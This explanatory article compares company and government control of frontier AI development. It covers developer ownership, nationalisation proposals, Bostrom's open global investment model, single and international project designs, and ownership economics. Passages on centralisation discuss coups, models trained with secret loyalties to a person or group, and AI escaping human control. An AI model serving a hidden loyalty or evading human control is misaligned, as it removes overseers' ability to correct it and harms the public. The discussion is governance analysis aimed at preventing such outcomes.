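# Company or government control of frontier AI development

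## Who builds frontier AI now, and what control means

Private companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. People disagree about whether companies should continue to build them, because many expect the models to become transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to profoundly change the economy, work and national security. Several of the companies openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Some people would leave development to competing companies, with more or less regulation. Others want a government to direct it or do it. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "control", which can mean owning the developer, paying for the work, or deciding what the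 developer trains and releases.

### The developers and their owners

Five American companies do most of the frontier work outside China in late 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Three of them are part of larger listed firms. Alphabet, Google's parent, owns Google DeepMind, and Meta builds its models in-house. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought his company xAI in February 2026, as the Indonesian news site JawaPos notes in *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026). SpaceX went public in June.

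A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of OpenAI's directors and can replace them at any time. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation held 26% of the shares when the company reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. Although Microsoft held slightly more than the foundation, it had no right to appoint a director. Later funding rounds may have changed these percentages. The foundation's interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

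Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company went public on 19 November 2026. The sale valued it at around $1.5 trillion and was the largest listing in history, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its two biggest corporate backers are Amazon, with close to 11%, and Alphabet, with nearly 10%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Alphabet also owns a competing frontier developer outright.

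China's leading developers are also firms, many of them private. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Beijing steers them through cybersecurity reviews, model registration, procurement and the allocation of computing power. It has less reason to seize them because a takeover could drive away the engineers and slow the work that make the firms useful.

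There is no public evidence that any government runs its own frontier project. A secret programme would leave little public trace, but the American and Chinese governments, which have the most obvious means and motive to run one, both appear to be working through companies.

### Owning, paying and deciding

Anthropic's new share structure separates control of the company from ownership and investment. Amazon and Alphabet have invested billions and each hold stock worth around $150 billion, but that stock carries no votes except where the law requires them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns 1.3%. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that he and his six co-founders jointly hold one special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters and no claim on profits. Public shareholders can therefore never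 hold more than 49.9% of the vote on those matters, however many ordinary shares they buy. An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds another single share, which lets it elect a majority of the board but also carries no claim on profits.

The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) interprets the purpose as insulating the company from investor pressure so that it can pursue what it considers best for humanity. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to weigh a stated public purpose against investors' interests. OpenAI's operating company is also one.

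Formal rights of this kind can be weaker than they look. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), in early October 2026, before the listing, the trust had the right to fill four of Anthropic's seven board seats but had filled only three. The board therefore had three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders, with the chief executive breaking ties, so the trust did not have the majority it was entitled to appoint. At OpenAI, a safety committee of the foundation is supposed to be able to halt the release of a model. The critics at Not For Private Gain (2026) call this a critical responsibility but write that the committee "supposedly" has the power, which suggests they have little faith in it.

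The third meaning matters most when comparing company and government control. From here on, "control" means the power to decide whether to train a model, when to stop training, and who may use the result. The Cairo Review similarly says that the word "nationalisation" hides the more precise questions of who has custody of a model, who can authorise its release, and who makes the final decision. Shareholders and paying customers can press a developer hard on all of these questions, but that does not give them the power to decide.

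By this test the companies still hold control in the United States, though less securely than a year ago. On 30 November 2026 Amodei asked Congress to give the government authority to block training runs or releases, which implies that it has no clear power to do so now. No new laws had passed in the eleven weeks since his first public appeal for oversight, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. The government has already intervened in a release once, however. In June 2026 it restricted access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 over a suspected security flaw, reportedly after a warning from Amazon's cloud division. Nobody had settled beforehand who was entitled to make that decision, and a cloud provider played a part in it.

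The same distinctions apply when the state is the investor. In June 2026 President Trump said the federal government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). The effect of such a stake would depend on its terms. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions two proposals. One would give citizens a share of AI profits through publicly held non-voting shares, which carry no say in how the company is run. The other would give governments "golden shares", which carry a veto when public safety is at risk but need not bring in much money.

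### The range of arrangements

Many arrangements fall between a company that does as it likes and a ministry that trains its own models. The table lists them roughly from least to most state involvement, with the international project last because it changes which states are involved as well as how much. Several examples come from outside AI because nobody has yet built frontier models under those arrangements.

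| Arrangement | Who owns the developer | Who decides on training and release | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly regulated company | Private shareholders | The company | Meta |
| Regulated company | Private shareholders | The company, within limits that a regulator enforces | A drugmaker, which needs approval before it sells a medicine |
| Company with a state shareholder | Private shareholders and a state | The company, unless the state's shares carry enough votes or a veto | Intel, the American chipmaker |
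| Contractor to the state | Private shareholders | The company decides on training; the contract settles what the state may do with the model | OpenAI in its work for the Pentagon |
| Government-led consortium | Firms and universities keep their own owners | The government, which also acquires the result | The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs |
| Government laboratory | The state | The state | Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, whose Falcon models trail the frontier |
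| Nationalised company | The state, after a takeover | The state, or managers whom it appoints | EDF, the French electricity company |
| International project | Member states jointly | A council of the members | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory |

A developer can fit in several rows. OpenAI is a lightly regulated company and a contractor, and it has a state-linked shareholder. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026) lists the Abu Dhabi fund MGX among OpenAI's existing investors. GIC, Singapore's state fund, holds about 1% of Anthropic, according to Under30CEO's *Anthropic IPO Prices Above Range in a Record Offering*. There is no sign that either fund has a say over what the companies train.

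The step from the first row to the second is now under discussion in Washington. Amodei's proposals to Congress include mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called this "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but startups cannot. Both men are arguing about how to regulate private developers, and neither is proposing that the state build AI itself.

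The fifth row, the government-led project, marks a larger change. In such a project, a government decides when training starts and stops and acquires the finished model, whoever does the work. The Manhattan Project fits this definition, although private firms such as DuPont built and ran some of its biggest plants. A government contract alone does not make a project government-led. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", a phrase that one of its own safety researchers publicly attacked (Fortune, 2026). But the agreement concerned use, and OpenAI continued to choose what to train.

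Nationalisation means a government taking ownership of a company or its assets, though most people who use the word mean something broader. Observers more often expect soft nationalisation, in which state control grows through contracts, equity stakes, security rules or legal compulsion, without a takeover. The Cairo Review sets out a plausible sequence for the United States. First the government demands to see what the companies are doing, through reporting and testing. Then it requires its permission for some training runs and releases. After that it draws the companies into classified work and directs part of their capacity. The first step is partly in place, since an executive order of June 2026 invites companies to voluntarily give the government 30 days of access to new models before release. The sequence is a forecast, and the later steps may never happen. It still describes current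 events better than a sudden takeover would, because each step moves some control to the state without changing ownership.

### How the question arose

Distrust of existing AI companies led to the founding of both OpenAI and Anthropic, which are now two of the largest companies in the industry. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit, and Musk wrote in 2023 that its purpose had been to be a counterweight to Google. Frontier research soon cost more than donations could cover, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in which investors could earn up to 100 times their stake, with anything above that going to the non-profit. The 2025 reorganisation removed this limit, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains. By then, Amodei and his colleagues had left to found Anthropic because they doubted that OpenAI would develop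 AI safely.

In the debate's best-known prediction, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He reasoned that once officials understood that AI far beyond human ability was close and would decide military power, they would not leave it to a startup with weak defences against Chinese espionage. He expected the leading companies to be drawn into one effort, perhaps through contracts or a joint venture that left them private in name. Merging a country's or alliance's separate frontier efforts into one project is called centralisation. It is a separate choice from nationalisation, because a government could own three competing laboratories or license one private monopoly.

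The dates he forecast have not yet passed. He has been largely right about official interest, but there is little sign so far of a single project. A takeover would also be harder than the wartime comparison suggests. The companies are tied into cloud contracts, chip purchases, energy deals and consumer products, and The Cairo Review lists compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law among the questions a government would have to resolve. Some people who want the state to have more influence also don't want a state project. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed an "open global investment" model, in which companies develop AGI and people and governments around the world can buy shares in them.

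Nationalisation became a topic for company heads in February 2026. The Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic because the company refused to allow two military uses of its models. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reported that OpenAI signed its own agreement within hours of Trump's order to end Anthropic's contracts. Altman defended the deal on X that weekend, writing that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. Futurism quotes both remarks and a warning from Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, that the industry's attitude to the military would end in nationalisation.

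Altman's sentence was closer to thinking aloud than to a proposal, though people have since cited it as one. He also had an interest in the answer, having just become the Pentagon's preferred supplier. One of his stated reasons for signing quickly was to calm a conflict that, in Fortune's account, had raised the prospect of the government nationalising an AI company. In his posts, he also called for a debate on whether elected governments or unelected companies should have more power over advanced AI. Open Forum's *Gods and demons* treats that passage as the more important one.

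That debate has widened since. In October 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for a full government takeover in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, which compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. The same month Altman described three possible futures to his staff, according to a report in The Information that Inc. Russia summarised. The first was an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The second was a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, which would absorb or supervise the big developers and supply models to member countries. In the third, which he reportedly included for completeness, a single developer would grow so powerful through self-improving AI that it could cut the others off from computing power.

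Altman also told his staff that OpenAI could not afford to give ground to its rivals. The worry about that position has a name, the race to the bottom, in which rivals each lower their safety to avoid falling behind, so that all end with less safety than they want. Two pizza shops that compete on delivery time can get into one. Riders from the first shop start to run red lights, riders from the second do the same to keep up, and before long both shops have the customers they began with and more injured riders. Either owner would prefer the old state of affairs, but the one who slows down alone loses orders. (A race to the top is the reverse: rivals raise safety because customers, staff or regulators reward it.)

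The other concept that recurs in arguments about private developers is the externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the decision. A household with a wood stove gets the warmth while the neighbours breathe some of the smoke. Similarly, a company that releases a model collects the revenue, but if a criminal uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the damage. Rivalry makes this problem worse, but even a company or government with no competitors can take risks that could harm other people.

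## The arguments for companies and for governments

The two main complaints against private developers are that they compete with one another and that their work can harm people outside the company. The case for leaving development to companies rests mostly on the weaknesses of governments, which decide slowly, serve one country, and tend to concentrate power. Most of the institutions that either side recommends do not exist yet, so the arguments depend heavily on how plausible their premises are.

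### What companies do better

According to the argument from speed, development should stay with companies because AI can change faster than legislatures can pass rules or diplomats can negotiate treaties, and companies can make good decisions in days. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, compares very rapid progress to a military campaign, which commanders in the field have to run by judgement because nobody can run it by regulation. But field commanders answer to a government, and a quick decision is useful only if it is a good one. Bostrom accepts much of this, and thinks that effective oversight of a fast-moving company might require officials who work inside it, or regular meetings between its managers and senior politicians.

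Another advantage of company control is that private investors have been willing to fund frontier development, which may cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A government would have to raise taxes, borrow or cut other programmes to fund it, and taxpayers would bear the loss if the project failed. However, investors expect a return, which gives managers a reason to release models early and sell them widely. A government project with nothing to sell could more easily withhold a worrying model.

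Companies can also hire and sell across borders. A state project would probably require security clearances, which exclude many foreign researchers, and it would have little commercial reason to serve customers abroad. This favours companies if talent is scarce and the benefits of AI should spread widely. But companies can hire and sell abroad only as long as their own governments allow it. Bostrom thinks the United States might restrict foreign sales of the most capable systems, and perhaps even sales to its own citizens, because they would have military uses. The US government has already restricted access to one American model, Fable 5.

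A less familiar argument for companies, made by Bostrom, is that other countries may be able to rely more on shares in an American company than on membership of an international organisation. Countries that help to build AGI will want assurance that the host country won't exclude them later, and the United States has sometimes broken its agreements with other governments. In Bostrom's example, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed during the war that their countries would go on cooperating on atomic energy after it, but Congress ended the cooperation with the McMahon Act in 1946, and Britain had to recreate the atomic bomb technology at great expense. Even a ratified treaty offers limited protection in American courts, because a later act of Congress overrides it. Private property is safer because the Fifth Amendment obliges the government to pay just compensation for whatever it takes, and foreign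 shareholders can sue under it.

A government that seized an AGI developer would owe the shareholders a fair price, but that compensation would not restore their control over the company. In one case from Bostrom's own history, the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux $100 million in 1980 for the Black Hills, which the army had seized a century earlier in breach of a treaty. The Sioux have refused the money ever since because they want the land. Washington can also freeze foreigners' assets in a security crisis, which is exactly when foreign shareholders would most want their rights.

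Finally, many people who distrust the companies still prefer several of them to one government project. Whoever controls transformative AI will hold unusual power, and that power is less dangerous when several organisations hold it and can expose or resist one another. In a regulated private industry, a model also goes ahead only if both the company and the government approve. Bostrom calls this a dual veto and points out that a government project has only one. These checks might fail if one company's models began to improve themselves much faster than anyone else's. Its competitors would no longer be a check on it, and regulators might understand too little of what was happening to use their veto.

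### Bostrom's open global investment model

Bostrom combines most of these arguments in one proposal, open global investment. AGI companies would be open to investors everywhere, and the host government would regulate their work and promise not to seize them.

His most detailed example is AGI Corp, a single listed American company. Any foreign country, including rivals of the United States, could own up to perhaps 20% of it, and charities would ideally hold a significant stake. The US government could forbid an unsafe release or halt training, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. To make that promise more believable, the company could spread its data centres over several countries. It could also build them to run only while enough partner countries keep sending a coded approval. Stopping the work would then take two thirds of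 those countries acting together.

The hope is that rich and powerful people abroad will want to protect a company they partly own, and will be less inclined to race against it or sabotage it. Bostrom concedes that this is currently nowhere near enough to make America's rivals give up their own projects. He is also unsure whether one company or several would be better, and he offers the model as an option to compare with others, without firmly committing to it. The model's main practical attraction is that the world already resembles it, more so since he wrote, because Anthropic and xAI's owner, SpaceX, have both gone public.

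One reader objected that the model would legitimise an enormous windfall for founders and early investors, some of whom may have made the world less safe. Bostrom answered that governments could tax the windfall, for example with an extra ten percentage points on gains above a trillion dollars, as long as the rates stayed well short of confiscation.

### Who would own AGI, and who would decide

Bostrom also claims that his model would be fairer to the world than a nationalised American project, and he supports this with Gini coefficients, which measure how unequally a group shares something on a scale from 0 to 1. Calculating the coefficient involves ranking people from those with the least to those with the most, then plotting the share of the total held by the bottom 10%, the bottom 20%, and so on up to 100%. The resulting line, called a Lorenz curve, is a straight diagonal if everyone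 holds the same amount, and falls further below that diagonal as inequality grows. If B is the area under the curve, the Gini coefficient is 1 − 2B. B is one half under perfect equality, which gives a coefficient of 0, and almost 0 if one person in a very large group owns everything, which gives a coefficient of almost 1.

Suppose that every American holds an equal stake in a nationalised project and nobody else holds any. Americans make up 4.2% of humanity, so the Lorenz curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under the curve, B, is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1. B is therefore 0.021, and the Gini coefficient, 1 − 2B, is about 0.96.

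World wealth has a coefficient of about 0.89. No standard database gives a figure for share ownership, so Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. (In the United States, the richest 1% own 54% of listed shares but only about 35% of all wealth.) On these figures, a company whose owners resembled the world's shareholders would be less unequal than the American project. Taxes would widen the difference, since governments in many countries would collect some of the profits and spend them on people who own no shares.

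The estimate for shares may be too low, though. If a fraction p of humanity owns any shares, and the Gini coefficient among those owners is g, then the coefficient for the whole world is 1 − p(1 − g). If g is 0.8, which would make shareholders somewhat more equal among themselves than the world is in wealth, then a world coefficient of 0.91 requires 45% of all people to own shares, directly or through something like a pension fund. If fewer than 21% do, share ownership is more unequal than the American project. The comparison is therefore closer than it appears from Bostrom's figures, and either option could be the more unequal one.

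A bigger problem is that a share is mainly a claim on profits and may carry very little control. Bostrom illustrates his model with ordinary shares that have one vote each and founders' shares that have a thousand. If those were the only two classes, founders who owned about 0.1% of the company could outvote everybody else. Anthropic's real structure has a similar effect, because its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote on most matters. If the other 49.9% were spread across humanity in the way that Bostrom estimates for shares in general, the votes would have a Gini coefficient of 0.95 to 0.96, about the same as the American project. Even that understates the concentration of control, since a group with 50.1% of the vote wins every vote on those matters.

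Many people who own shares through funds don't vote. Three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together control about 25% of the votes in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Bostrom compares them to elected politicians, who also make decisions on behalf of many others. Unlike voters choosing a politician, though, people mostly choose an index fund for its fees, not for how its manager will vote. Early investors can also lack a vote. A reader who commented on Bostrom's paper recalled turning down a chance to invest in Anthropic, when it was worth $1 billion, through an intermediary whose manager would have held all the votes.

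The people who train a model may also have more influence than any shareholder, because they can make it favour their own interests over everyone else's. Bostrom's best defence is that a nationalised American project would give 95.8% of humanity no formal vote and no dividend, whereas his model would at least pay the foreigners who could afford to invest. His model is therefore a reasonable plan for sharing money but a much weaker one for sharing power, because shareholders who are always outvoted have little more power than people with no vote.

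### What governments do better

The externality argument for government control rests on the limits of liability. Courts can make a developer pay for the harm its model does to strangers, but only up to what it owns, and a large enough disaster would cost far more. The company therefore has reason to take risks that the public would refuse, so, on this argument, a body that represents the public should make the decision. Someone who accepts those premises could still prefer private development, because a government could make developers insure themselves against catastrophe, or require a licence, without running the project. A national government also creates externalities, since the American government could endanger the whole world with its project while being accountable only to Americans.

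Developers with rivals risk falling behind if they are cautious, and without rivals they would lose that reason to hurry. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that a single project could set one threshold for pausing without worrying that a less careful competitor would gain by ignoring it. This is probably the best argument for merging developers, but it is not a good argument for government ownership as such. A country that merged its companies would still have foreign rivals, and a government with authority over several companies could order them all to pause at once.

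Voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. This point is central to *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, which researches how the world might manage the arrival of very advanced AI. Company boards exist to run businesses, and nobody has tested them as a way to govern political power. Democracy has a better record at that than any other system tried. If AGI will confer political power, democratic governments have the stronger claim to it. But voters can only punish what they can see, and even most members of Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project. Elections also come years apart, while important decisions might be made within weeks. And a government that controls transformative AI might use it to avoid ever losing an election.

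States are also better able than companies to keep secrets from other states and to make agreements with them. A developer's most important secrets are its models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without training it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites research by the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, that found developers may be unable to protect their weights from a determined state without government help. Companies also cannot sign treaties to limit AI development. Both premises are sound, but they show only that a government must take part. It could protect private developers much as it protects the makers of fighter aircraft, by vetting staff and placing its own people on site, and it could sign treaties that bind every company under its laws.

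### One Western project or several

Regulation can therefore address much of the case for government control. It isn't enough to answer the argument from rivalry, because competition between a country's own developers ends completely only if the country has just one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, considers whether that would be better by comparing several competing Western projects with a single one that works closely with the US government. They call it a rough research note, and it relies on reasoning rather than data.

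A merger would reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps by less than expected. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could slow separate companies too. A merger would also end any competition among these developers to be safer. Competitors look for faults in one another's models and publish safety research to seem responsible, and they have reason to build safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer.

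The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A country with a large lead has time to stop and test, so a merger might calm the race if it made America's lead longer. Pooling the West's computing power should speed up American work, though bureaucracy and the lack of competition could slow it down. But China would probably respond. A merger would clearly signal that Washington meant to reach AGI first, which would give Beijing a strong reason to merge its own developers, and it might do so more efficiently. China might also try harder to steal the weights, or even blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Even with a longer lead, if the American government had presented the merger to the public as a way to beat China, it would struggle to justify a pause when one was most useful.

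Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. A single project would have more resources than any one company has now, and fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems cheaply, so everyone else would be weaker in comparison. It would also be closer to the White House, because a president could give one project all the attention he would otherwise divide among several companies.

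The worst outcome would be a coup, in which a small group uses AI to take power and keep it. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. Bostrom notes that AGI could automate much of policing, propaganda, intelligence work and warfare, which would make many of those people unnecessary. The leaders of a single project would have sole access to the best systems. They would also find it easier to give a model a secret loyalty, which means training it to serve a particular person or group without anyone else knowing. With several projects, engineers at one might discover a secret loyalty in a model from another. But competition could also help plotters, because a chief executive rushing to beat rivals has an excuse to skip the checks that would catch them.

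Merging the companies' projects into one could improve or weaken security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, more money and better government help. It would also attract stronger attacks, which might come sooner, before the defences were ready. If it grew larger than all the separate companies combined, it would have more people and buildings to protect. Hadshar and Davidson think that a merger would do more to keep model weights away from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive after a merger.

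They tentatively judge that centralisation would do more harm than good, because it seems likely to increase the concentration of power, while the gains in safety and security are doubtful. They have seen no convincing plan to stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks and balances. Their judgement also depends on the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, which they put at below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% could agree with most of their analysis and still prefer a single project.

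On that more pessimistic view, the number of developers matters even if nobody races. If three projects each had an independent 5% chance of building an AI that escaped human control, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 14%. Three projects would also have three chances to discover a reliable safety method, and a project that found one might share it. The effect of adding developers therefore depends on whether one success is enough to protect everyone and whether one failure is enough to ruin everyone.

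Hadshar and Davidson also reject the common claim that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but the market can support two if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. They think the choice between a single project and several developers matters less than how well either is designed. A well-designed single project might only train and test models, then share versions close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Several developers could also stay in business but need permission from a central body before training a much more capable model.

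### The first project as a world government

In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought considers a more extreme scenario and comes to a different preference. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whose instructions it follows when its written principles are unclear, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If the AGI quickly improved itself into superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, the board might be able to disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a similar system. The rules for running the project would then in effect be a constitution for the world.

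A company would be a bad choice for that role. Its AGI might obey the chief executive, or a board that he could outwit, win over or ignore. Even if the board kept control, it would answer to the largest shareholders. Forethought also expects the government to step in once a company became that powerful. Officials would then set up a government-led project anyway, but in a hurry and without foreign partners, so it would be better to plan one in advance.

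Forethought accepts that a company is the developer least likely to become a world government, because its own state is much stronger and can seize it. No one within the country could seize a government-led project. Private development might therefore make world domination less likely, even if domination by a company would be worse. The argument for government control depends heavily on the forecast that the state will eventually take over, but that forecast could be wrong. Forethought claims only that the scenario makes a government-led project more desirable than it would otherwise be, not that such a project is best overall.

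To reduce the risk of dictatorship, Forethought wants a group of democracies to run the project, so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. It doesn't insist on including every country. Going from one ruler to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, while going from several hundred million people to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten or twenty. By that reckoning, most of the gain comes from avoiding a single ruler, though people in the excluded countries might not be persuaded.

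### Safety features for a single project

A single project would be safer only if its leaders used their freedom from competition to slow down when they needed to. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features to help with this, but takes no position on whether a merger would be wise. Four concern daily work: rules for reporting dangers, procedures for pausing, a board with binding powers, and independent audits and risk estimates. The other three are a division to plan for crises with foreign rivals, a programme to develop ways to verify treaties, and limits on how much of the project's research AI may carry out.

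The leadership would receive reports at regular intervals, whenever the project scaled up its computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability listed as dangerous. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a designated colleague, much as any Toyota worker can stop the production line by pulling a cord. Longer pauses would require approval from increasingly senior people. The person who called the halt might have to justify it to the audit and risk teams within an hour, and the board would hear of a credible threat a few hours later. The president could also order an immediate halt, but the board would have the final say on whether to resume.

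The board would also vote at fixed checkpoints, including before training, after its first stage, and before staff used a model for their own research. Each time, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. The project could continue only if a supermajority agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to make these votes binding, because advice is easy to ignore. The board that oversees safety at America's nuclear weapons facilities, for example, can demand a response from the Department of Energy but can't force it to comply. She also admits that nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. If the project kept to its own rules, it would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time.

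Most of these features don't require a merger. A law could give employees at private companies the same right to halt a training run, or oblige the companies to present safety cases to a public board. The added benefit of a merger is that the developer could obey such rules without losing ground to a domestic competitor. The features also do little to prevent coups, and Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power outside her scope. Her board would judge whether a model was technically safe, but it would have no power over what the government then did with a safe model, which is what worries Hadshar and Davidson most.

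### An international project

An international project is meant to keep the benefits of having a single developer without letting one country control it. The philosopher William MacAskill describes a detailed version in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. He models it on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. Member countries invested in Intelsat, received a financial return, and had votes roughly in proportion to their stakes. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, the United States promoted the network partly to win a victory over the Soviet Union in the space race.

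MacAskill's version would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The last four are included because they supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other countries, including China, could join later. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work, and members would ban large training runs outside the project unless it gave permission. This monopoly is the main safety benefit, since the project could slow down for a few months at a critical stage without being overtaken by a member's own companies.

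The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The founders would hold 67% of the votes between them, so together they could outvote everyone else. But the United States would need at least five of the other eight founders to agree, which is a real limit on its power. As further safeguards, half the computing power would sit outside the United States, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

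MacAskill thinks the United States might agree because it would share the costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips, while keeping most of the control. Its partners could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment if it went ahead alone. He concedes that such threats seem far-fetched today and would become plausible only if governments believed AGI was close. Bostrom doubts that governments could agree on a treaty quickly enough, and expects an international workforce to make espionage harder to prevent. The fate of the wartime atomic agreement with Britain is also a bad sign. An American government that was close to AGI might decide it no longer needed its partners, and half the computing power would already be on its territory. The switches and the divided weights are meant to prevent that, but nobody has tested such devices against a superpower determined to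 get around them.

MacAskill tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, but he worries that it would be more bureaucratic, make worse decisions and concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal, because he now thinks it more likely that AI will improve itself less explosively than he had feared, and that companies will solve alignment, the problem of making AI do what its developers intend, because their customers demand it. If both happen, the world will have much less need for a monopoly.

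## Mathematical models of ownership and of races

Most people accept that a private owner will cut some corners that a public one would not, and that a developer with a rival will give up some safety. Much of the disagreement so far is about the size of these effects. Economists have used equations to model what each effect's size depends on. Nobody has measured most of the quantities in these equations for AI, so the percentages below are illustrations, not forecasts.

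### Ownership when a contract cannot specify quality

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), ask when a government should run a service with its own employees and when it should hire a contractor. The choice matters because a contract can't describe good service completely. In a prison, their main example, a contract can specify the number of guards but not how well they should handle a tense cell block. If it could specify everything, the government could hold either kind of manager to it, and the choice would hardly matter.

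Whoever runs the prison can put effort into cutting costs, which may also lower quality, and into improving quality. A private contractor can cut costs without approval and keep the whole saving. He has to bargain with the government to be paid for an improvement, and they split its value equally. A public manager needs the government's approval for either kind of change. He is also easier to replace, because the government can carry out part of his idea without him, so he gets a smaller share of the gain. The contractor therefore works hard on both but ignores the damage his cost cuts do to quality, while the public manager takes that damage into account but has little reason to work hard.

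To compare these two faults, suppose that effort e on cutting costs saves 4√e but lowers quality by a share θ of that saving, while effort i on improvements adds quality worth 4√i. The contractor gets half the value of an improvement, and the public manager gets a quarter of any net gain.

The contractor chooses e to maximise 4√e − e, which gives e = 4, a saving of 8 and harm of 8θ. He chooses i to maximise half of 4√i, minus i, which gives i = 1 and an improvement worth 4. The benefits minus the harm come to 12 − 8θ and the effort costs 5, so society gains 7 − 8θ.

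The public manager gets a quarter of 4(1 − θ)√e, so he chooses √e = (1 − θ)/2. Society gains 1.75(1 − θ)² from his savings after subtracting his effort. On improvements he chooses i = 1/4, which adds 2 in quality, or 1.75 after effort. The total is 1.75(1 + (1 − θ)²). Public ownership is better once θ exceeds about 0.63, which means each dollar saved does more than about 63 cents of harm.

One can extend the example by making the contractor pay for half the harm he causes. The table compares this arrangement with the others and with the best achievable result.

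| Harm per dollar saved (θ) | Private owner | Public owner | Private owner who pays for half the harm | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.25 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.63 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 1 | −1.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Partial liability beats public ownership in every row, because the contractor still has reasons to innovate and becomes more careful about cutting costs. This supports regulating private developers when a court can measure the harm afterwards, but not when the harm is a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for. Skipping a safety test might save a developer a million dollars and cause a hundred million in expected harm, which would put θ at 100. Unregulated ownership would then be disastrous, while a public manager would make no such savings, because he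 gains nothing from those that do more harm than good.

The result also depends on how easily the government can replace its manager. Leading AI researchers are hard to replace, so in a government project they might bargain as successfully as a contractor. If the public manager got half of any net gain instead of a quarter, public ownership would produce 3(1 + (1 − θ)²) and would be better whenever θ exceeded one third. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* instead attributes weak public incentives to governments being more willing to cover their own managers' overspending. If that is the cause, hiring irreplaceable researchers wouldn't solve the problem.

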